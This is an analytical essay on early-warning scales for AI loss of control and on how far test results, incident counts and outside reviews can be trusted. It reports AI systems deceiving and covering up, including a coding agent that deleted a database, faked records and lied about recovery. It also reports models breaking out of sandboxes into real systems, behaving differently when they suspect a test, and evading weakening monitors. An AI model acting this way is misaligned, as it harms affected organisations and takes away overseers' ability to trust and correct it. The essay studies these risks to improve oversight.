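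The AI list has seven indicators. A system may scheme, which means pursuing unwanted goals while appearing to share its makers' goals. It may deceive people, manipulate vulnerable users, resist shutdown or correction, or acquire access and resources without permission. Its good behaviour may drift over time. The last indicator is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns the wrong goal in training but nobody can tell until conditions change. In one experiment, researchers trained a system on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin to the middle, the system ignored it and kept going right.

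Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write that all seven have already appeared in experiments or real use. The warning level depends on where they appear, how often, and in what combination:

| Level | Main criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No signs in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Signs only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies that point to the same indicator |
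| 3, high | Repeated incidents with a consistent pattern; two or more indicators in the same system |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections fail, with harm on a large scale |

Between Levels 3 and 4, people lose the ability to return a system to a safe state without destructive measures.

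Tkeshelashvili and colleagues take no position on the current level, and their criteria don't settle it, because it's unclear whether a case has to meet all the criteria for a level or only one. In one of their cases, an AI coding system wiped a company's database in 2025, created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the loss, and falsely claimed that nobody could undo the deletion. They classify this as deception, scheming and self-preservation. Those three indicators, together with the concealment and measurable harm, meet three of the four criteria for Level 4. But they also call the case isolated and quickly contained, which sounds like Level 2.

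The three indicators in this case (deception, scheming and self-preservation) also overlap so much that a single lie can count as all of them. Finding all three in one cover-up may therefore add little to finding deception alone. In debt forecasting, by contrast, a past default and high short-term debt are separate facts, so finding both is more worrying than finding only one.

### Has anyone tested the thresholds?

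The scale came from four closed-door expert discussions, follow-up interviews, and two exercises in which participants acted out an AI crisis. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not describe testing its thresholds against outcomes. In the interview with IST, they call their findings "probabilistic and forward-looking", but they do not assign probabilities to the levels.

Nobody can test Level 5 yet, but researchers could test the lower levels. They could ask several groups to grade the same 50 incidents and see whether the groups agree. They could then grade the leading AI products every January and check whether those at Level 3 do more harm during the year than those at Level 1. Thresholds fitted to many past debt crises often did much worse on later ones, so thresholds that haven't been fitted to any cases deserve even less trust.

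The level could also rise because people use AI more. If one task in ten million goes wrong, 100 million tasks a month produce ten incidents and a billion produce 100. Incidents would go from sporadic to widespread without any change in the systems. More incidents mean more harm, but the rate per task would better show whether the systems themselves were becoming more dangerous.

The opposite error, a low reading despite real danger, is more serious. A system that behaves well while it waits for an opportunity would produce few or no incidents, so the scale could stay low until the system acted. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that the dangerous systems may already be widely used by Level 4.

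### The incidents of 2026

By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases in which its AI agents misbehaved, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Like other incident records, this count depends partly on what the company finds and discloses. It also isn't a rate, because it doesn't account for how many tasks the agents performed.

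Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked the model Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access, and the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic builds into its general-release models were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Because the model had internet access and lacked its usual safeguards, this rate doesn't indicate how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

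*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines four other occasions on which Claude models broke into real computer systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, so they acted as they would in a test. But someone had set up the test wrongly, and the targets were real. These cases suggest that a model may do real damage because it thinks it is only in a test, whereas most worries about evaluation awareness concern models that behave better when they recognise one.

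Anthropic has given more than one explanation of such incidents. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a critic's complaint that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents resulted from a misconfiguration and were not evidence of misaligned goals. The company later backed away from this explanation. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it blamed poor operational security but also two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The explanation matters for any warning system because analysts who treat an incident as a configuration error may not count it as a sign of danger.

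### From 39% to 3.1%

Test results improved sharply later in the year. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes tests in which Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to confine them. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while its successor, Mythos 5.2, did so in 3.1%.

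The new model may just behave better. But it also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes separate tests in which a pre-release version considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

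A simple equation shows how much recognition could matter. Let a be the share of scenarios in which a model recognises the test, x its rate of misbehaviour when it does, and y its rate when it doesn't. The test then measures

r = ax + (1 − a)y

Suppose Mythos 5.2 still misbehaved in 39% of the scenarios it didn't recognise as tests, and never in the others. It would score 3.1% if it recognised about 92% of the scenarios, which is below AISI's 96%. If it recognised 96% of Anthropic's scenarios and always behaved well in those, a score of 3.1% could mean that it misbehaved in as many as 78% of the rest. If recognition made no difference to its behaviour, it would have misbehaved in only 3.1% of the rest.

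The high figure is an extreme case. AISI and Anthropic used different tests, and a model that considers whether it is being tested hasn't necessarily concluded that it is. A model that almost always suspects a test may also behave well almost all the time, including during real work. But that safety would be fragile, because it would fail whenever the model became sure that a situation was real.

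Another result in the same report supports better behaviour as the explanation. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 3.3%, almost the same as Mythos 5.2, although Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. If suspicion explained most of the improvement, Opus 5.5 would probably have done noticeably worse. This evidence is modest because models may not voice every suspicion.

The improvement could also be real but narrow. A model might learn to leave outside credentials alone without becoming less willing to cause harm in other ways. The researcher Ajeya Cotra points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or taught them to game the benchmarks companies report.

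### How to tell the explanations apart

Researchers can start by looking only at the scenarios in which the model shows no sign of suspecting a test. If it suspects one in 96% of 1,000 scenarios, 40 are left. At the old rate of 39%, it would misbehave in about 16 of those 40, and at 3.1% in about one. Even a sample this small could therefore distinguish between these rates if researchers knew which scenarios the model believed were real. They mostly have to infer this from its written reasoning, which may be incomplete. The scenarios that raise no suspicion may also be simpler than the others and offer less temptation to misbehave.

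Researchers can avoid the second problem by changing how strongly the model suspects a test while keeping the task the same. OpenAI and Apollo Research did this kind of work in 2025 and found evidence that being aware of a test causes models to misbehave covertly less often, according to a summary by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. This shows that recognising a test can lower the score, but not how much of the fall from 39% to 3.1% it explains. To find out, researchers would have to repeat the experiment on both Mythos models.

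| Evidence | If behaviour has improved | If the model mainly recognises tests better |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios the model takes for real | Misbehaviour is rare | Misbehaviour is still common |
| Experiments that reduce suspicion | The score hardly changes | The score gets much worse |
| An unfamiliar test, run on the old and new models | The new model still does much better | The gap shrinks, unless it recognises this test too |
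| Records of real use | Fewer incidents per million tasks | About as many as before |

Records of real use are the most direct evidence, but they include only the incidents that someone notices. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at AISI, examines the properties that let a monitor catch a misbehaving AI agent. The monitor is often another AI model that reads the agent's actions and sometimes its written reasoning. The researchers found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. If monitors miss more misbehavior, recorded incidents per task could fall while real ones rise, much as good and bad paths can look alike in EleutherAI's model.

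### Going back to old models and old records

Developers could keep their old models and retest them whenever researchers invent a better test, adapting the method that Horn and colleagues used to find hidden debt.

Suppose an old model misbehaved in 4% of scenarios on last year's test, and its successor in 1%. On a better test, the old model misbehaves in 20% of scenarios. If the successor misbehaves in 5%, it still does so only a quarter as often as the old model, although both are worse than they first seemed. If it also misbehaves in 20%, it had only become better at passing last year's test. Without the old model for comparison, nobody could tell whether the successor's 20% meant that it was worse or that the test was better.

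Developers can also search old records, as Anthropic did after its models broke into real systems. It first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Preparing for an outside review then helped to uncover a fourth, from January. While gathering material in August to share with METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic came across a set of transcripts containing the incident, which the scan had missed.

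Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. That is reassuring, but four incidents are a small sample. A method that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the behavior of other Claude models, which may share its blind spots.

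Official ratings can also change in hindsight. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic retroactively worsened one of its ratings for chemical and biological risk after discovering an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous content. The earlier rating had been too favourable for months without anyone knowing. A record of such revisions would help outsiders decide how far to trust the next rating.

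Retrospective audits can reveal misbehaviour that people overlooked, but if a system has never acted on its unwanted goals, its old transcripts may contain no sign of them. Testing the old model again can reveal more, because a new test may give it an opportunity to misbehave that it never had.

### A low rating from a weak test

The most detailed public case that current risk is low comes from a developer, Anthropic. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, among other things, that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. The report acknowledges that models may recognize that they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes, and that their capabilities or tendencies could change suddenly with scale. It rates the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from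 "very low" in the previous report.

In October, three METR researchers assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

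Their doubt about detection greatly reduces what we can learn from the rating. Suppose we initially estimate a 10% chance that the risk is high, and a company's methods always give a low rating when the risk is low. If the methods also give a low rating in 60% of high-risk cases, a low rating reduces our estimate only to about 6%. If they miss just 10% of high-risk cases, a low rating reduces it to about 1%. We can learn which estimate to use only by testing the methods themselves, for example by building a model with a known hidden flaw and seeing whether auditors find it.

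An argument that relies on models' limited capabilities also stops holding once they become capable enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the length of task AI models complete half the time, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows tenfold a year. The October review concerned models from July, so at that rate the measure had nearly doubled by publication.

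Unlike the speculators in Krugman's model, developers can't calculate when the argument will stop holding. Nobody knows how capable a misaligned model would have to be to escape control, and Kinniment and colleagues report that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Thresholds that companies set in advance don't remove this uncertainty, and they are of limited use as early warnings if people are still debating months later whether a model has crossed them. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

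### Are outside reviewers like auditors?

EU governments must report their deficits under common accounting rules, and Eurostat can publicly question the figures, as it did with Greece's. Outside reviewers of AI companies have only some of Eurostat's advantages.

Outside reviewers' access has improved. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company had the right to veto or redact their review, though it made no redactions. Since October, six METR staff have had almost the same access to internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Akinai (2026), writing for the Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, reports that Anthropic can't stop the METR staff from publishing their risk analysis.

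Giving reviewers better access doesn't necessarily let others check their work. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive internal data and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. When the chair of a House of Commons committee asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied that the company could not share the missing material because it might help other developers move faster. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work."

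*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accountants with comparable ties could not legally audit a client, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

The complaint about authority is stronger than the one about independence. METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's work. Its earlier *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that a previous Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. But METR can't compel a company to hand over data, correct a rating or stop using a model.

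Cotra thinks talk of "auditing" is premature for a more basic reason. Auditors check claims against agreed standards, and AI companies don't yet make standardised claims about loss of control that could be checked this way. There is no settled method for measuring whether a system might try to undermine human control. AISI hopes to help develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says AISI is not seeking to impose requirements. For now, a reviewer can say that a company's argument is weak, but usually can't say how far off its figure is, as Eurostat could with Greece's deficit.

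Regular reviews would narrow the gap even before anyone agrees on standards. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than reviewing a single model at its public release. If reviewers repeated the same measurements every few months and kept the results, researchers could compare them with incidents that came to light afterwards and find out which measurements had given any warning.
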